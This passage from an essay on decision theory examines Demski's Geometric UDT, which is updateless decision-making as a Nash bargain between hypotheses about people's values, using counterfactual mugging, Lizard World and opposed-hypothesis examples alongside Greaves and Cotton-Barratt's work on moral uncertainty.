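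Demski defends the rule as a guarantee that holds whatever people's true values are, and compares it to the guarantees that statisticians look for when they estimate an unknown frequency. He told a commenter that Geometric UDT is better by our true values, whichever they turn out to be. That is true compared with an updateful machine but not compared with UDT, because the machine that makes only rainbows gets 240 instead of 160 if people value rainbows. UDT's policy can't be improved for one hypothesis without harming the other, so no rule could beat it under both. Geometric UDT instead provides insurance in case people turn out to value puppies. Demski mentions that the kind of worst-case reasoning Kosoy uses could also justify such insurance, though this wasn't his own argument. Of the four policies in the table, dividing the land does have the best worst case.

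Another commenter thought the trouble came from giving the machine the wrong aim. The designers, in this commenter's view, should have told it to make its own output match what it learns about people, rather than to make outputs right across all worlds. The machine would then learn, because this aim removes the dependence between the worlds. Demski had already declined to rule out such dependence, arguing that people's real values may include it.

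### What happens to the lizards

Whether the rule protects against Lizard World depends on what the lizards reward. In the doctor's version, they reward anyone who would ignore a useful test on Earth. The updateful fallback is to follow the test, which is worth 80 on Earth. Ignoring the test is worth only 50 there, so the rule excludes it whatever the lizards offer.

In Demski's original version, the lizards reward updateful behaviour. An updateful agent refuses to pay Omega, so the fallback already earns the lizards' whole reward. Any chance of paying would reduce what the agent gets in Lizard World, and nothing it could do in return would make up the loss there. Geometric UDT therefore refuses Omega even if the prior gives Lizard World one chance in a billion and the reward is a dollar, whereas UDT would pay. *Geometric UDT* doesn't apply the rule to Lizard World, but this result follows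 directly from the formula, and it is a serious defect in a rule meant to stop strange worlds from controlling the agent.

The bargaining solution depends on the fallback, which is the outcome if no deal is reached. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use Nash's formula for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. They point out that no fact settles what would happen if the theories failed to agree, since nobody is actually negotiating. The fallback could be the available outcome that each theory ranks worst, a lottery over which theory to follow, or doing nothing. When there are two options and the fallback is the worst outcome for each theory, they prove that Nash's formula selects a lottery in which the chance of each option equals the person's credence in the theory that favours it.

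Suppose that the prior gives Earth 99 per cent and Lizard World 1 per cent, and that the lizards pay B dollars multiplied by the agent's chance of refusing. If the agent pays Omega with probability x and the fallback is $0 under both hypotheses, it maximises

(4,950x)^0.99 · (B(1 − x))^0.01.

The answer is x = 0.99 for every value of B. The agent pays 99 times in 100 however much the lizards offer, while an agent that follows UDT refuses every time once B exceeds $490,050. This makes precise Demski's 2024 idea that a fair prior shouldn't give much to greedy worlds. But with this fallback the agent is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as an updateful agent under every hypothesis. Lizard World loses out in this case, but the formula would treat a sensible hypothesis the same way.

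### Which hypotheses get a seat

The exponents in that calculation come from a second version of Demski's rule, which raises each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability. He adds them to make the result depend less on how the agent divides its prior. In the five-offer case without exponents, suppose we split heads into two hypotheses, one with rain the next day and one without, and leave tails whole. The heads factor appears twice in the product, so the agent accepts three offers instead of two. With exponents, each heads hypothesis has an exponent of 1/4, and the agent still accepts two. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that, with exponents, splitting a party into identical copies changes nothing, because x^a · x^b = x^(a+b).

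The order of the products doesn't depend on whether gains are above or below 1, because measuring every gain in units a hundred times larger divides every product by the same number. So one commenter was wrong to worry that the exponents would favour improbable hypotheses whenever gains were below 1. The commenter's reason was that raising a fraction to a small power makes it larger.

The same commenter also objected that two losses multiply to a positive number, so the formula is incomplete as written. In the simple puppies case, where each hypothesis counts only its own world, a machine that learns what people value and makes the opposite loses 100 under one hypothesis and 90 under the other. The product is 9,000, compared with zero for the fallback, so the formula picks the worst policy available. Adding Nash's condition that no party may fall below its fallback fixes this, as the commenter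 expected.

#### Opposed hypotheses

Demski himself reports a harder problem. Suppose the prior for the mountains and meadows also includes a hypothesis that people want as many statues as possible and another that they want as few as possible. Dividing the land between rainbows and puppies doesn't affect the number of statues, so the gain under both statue hypotheses is zero, and the product is 40 × 20 × 0 × 0 = 0. Changing the number of statues would cause a loss under one of them, so every permitted policy scores zero, and the rule ranks dividing the land equal to staying with the fallback.

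A commenter asked whether one conflicting pair spoils the whole bargain, and Demski agreed that it does, unless he had made a mistake. The question suggests leaving out any hypothesis that can't gain and letting the others bargain, provided they don't harm it. This works for exact opposites but doesn't help much with near-opposites that can both gain a little. Nash's formula depends only on proportional changes, so doubling a gain of 0.001 counts as much as doubling a gain of 40, and the machine might give up half of the rainbows' gain to achieve it.

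The problem gets worse as the prior gets broader. If every utility function in the prior has an exact negative, which Demski expects to be common with machine-learning methods, no policy can improve on the fallback without harming some hypothesis. The agent then falls back on updateful behaviour and refuses Omega. Demski suggests that the rule might protect only a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes what people really value. Someone then has to decide in advance which hypotheses belong, which is close to the problem of choosing a prior.

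#### One bargain or many

The results also depend on how many decisions the agent bargains over at once. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to donate a fixed sum to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to two theories. According to the first, donating to reduce extinction risk is much better than donating to the homeless, and killing is slightly better than not killing. According to the second, not killing is much better, and donating to the homeless is slightly better.

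| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Each cell gives the value by the first theory and then by the second. If Jenny bargains over both choices together, she reduces extinction risk and lets the two die, which is worth 9 by both theories. If she bargains over each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each, which is worth 0 on average by both. An updateless agent chooses a whole policy, so it would naturally bargain over everything together. No real agent can do that, and the answer may depend on how the bargain is divided into manageable parts. Ordinary expected-value reasoning avoids this problem when the value of one choice doesn't depend on the other.

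Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one way of maximising expected value across moral theories. Part of their reason is that the formula depends only on each theory's expected gain, so it treats dividing a charitable budget between two causes the same as tossing a weighted coin to decide which cause gets all of it. The same is true of Geometric UDT. A machine could satisfy the bargain with a lottery that might leave people who value puppies with none.

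### Dividing the prior by what one cares about

Demski treats uncertainty about values as uncertainty about the prior by making the agent uncertain about statements such as "people value puppies". A commenter asked whether the correct prior then depends on one's values. Demski answered that preferences already depend on both probabilities and utilities in ordinary decision theory, and that under UDT a probability looks more like a measure of how much the agent cares about a branch.

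In the updateless formula, each world contributes P(w) · u(w, π), so only the product of probability and utility affects the choice. An agent that gives heads a probability of one third, and counts a dollar on heads as worth two dollars on tails, makes the same choices as one that gives both sides one half and counts all dollars equally. An observer can't tell the two agents apart from their behaviour under one fixed policy.

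Demski's 2026 essay on decision problems uses this to suggest how updateless an agent should be. The agent divides its prior into parts, and the division represents what it might turn out to care about, which he calls its moral uncertainty. A policy is acceptable if no other policy does better in one part without doing worse in another. If there is only one part, the agent maximises its average utility over the whole prior and follows UDT. If the division is fine enough, he says, the correct behaviour is completely updateful.

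In the counterfactual mugging, an agent with one part pays because its expected gain is $4,950. An agent that puts heads and tails in separate parts may refuse, since paying costs $100 in one of them. It cares about its wealth in the actual world, so what it cares about depends partly on how the coin landed. An agent might also put both sides of an ordinary coin in one part but each possible value of a digit of π in its own part. It would pay in the coin version of the problem and could refuse in the digit version, a position one of Demski's readers leaned towards.

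Demski says that he hasn't completely worked out this picture, and the claim about fine divisions is too strong. Suppose Omega plays the game in both directions on one toss. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, and it also pays the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An updateful agent refuses on both sides and gets nothing. An agent that pays on both sides gets $9,900 either way. Even with heads and tails in separate parts, refusing is unacceptable by Demski's condition, because paying is better in both. The tails branch can gain from a deal here, unlike in the five-offer case. Geometric UDT would pay as well, since both branches improve on the fallback.

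A finer division therefore makes an agent updateful only about sacrifices that don't benefit the branch where the agent makes them. On this view, one agent can pay Omega in the ordinary mugging while another with the same evidence refuses, and neither has made a mistake, because they care about different things. Demski doesn't say how an agent should discover which division is its own.
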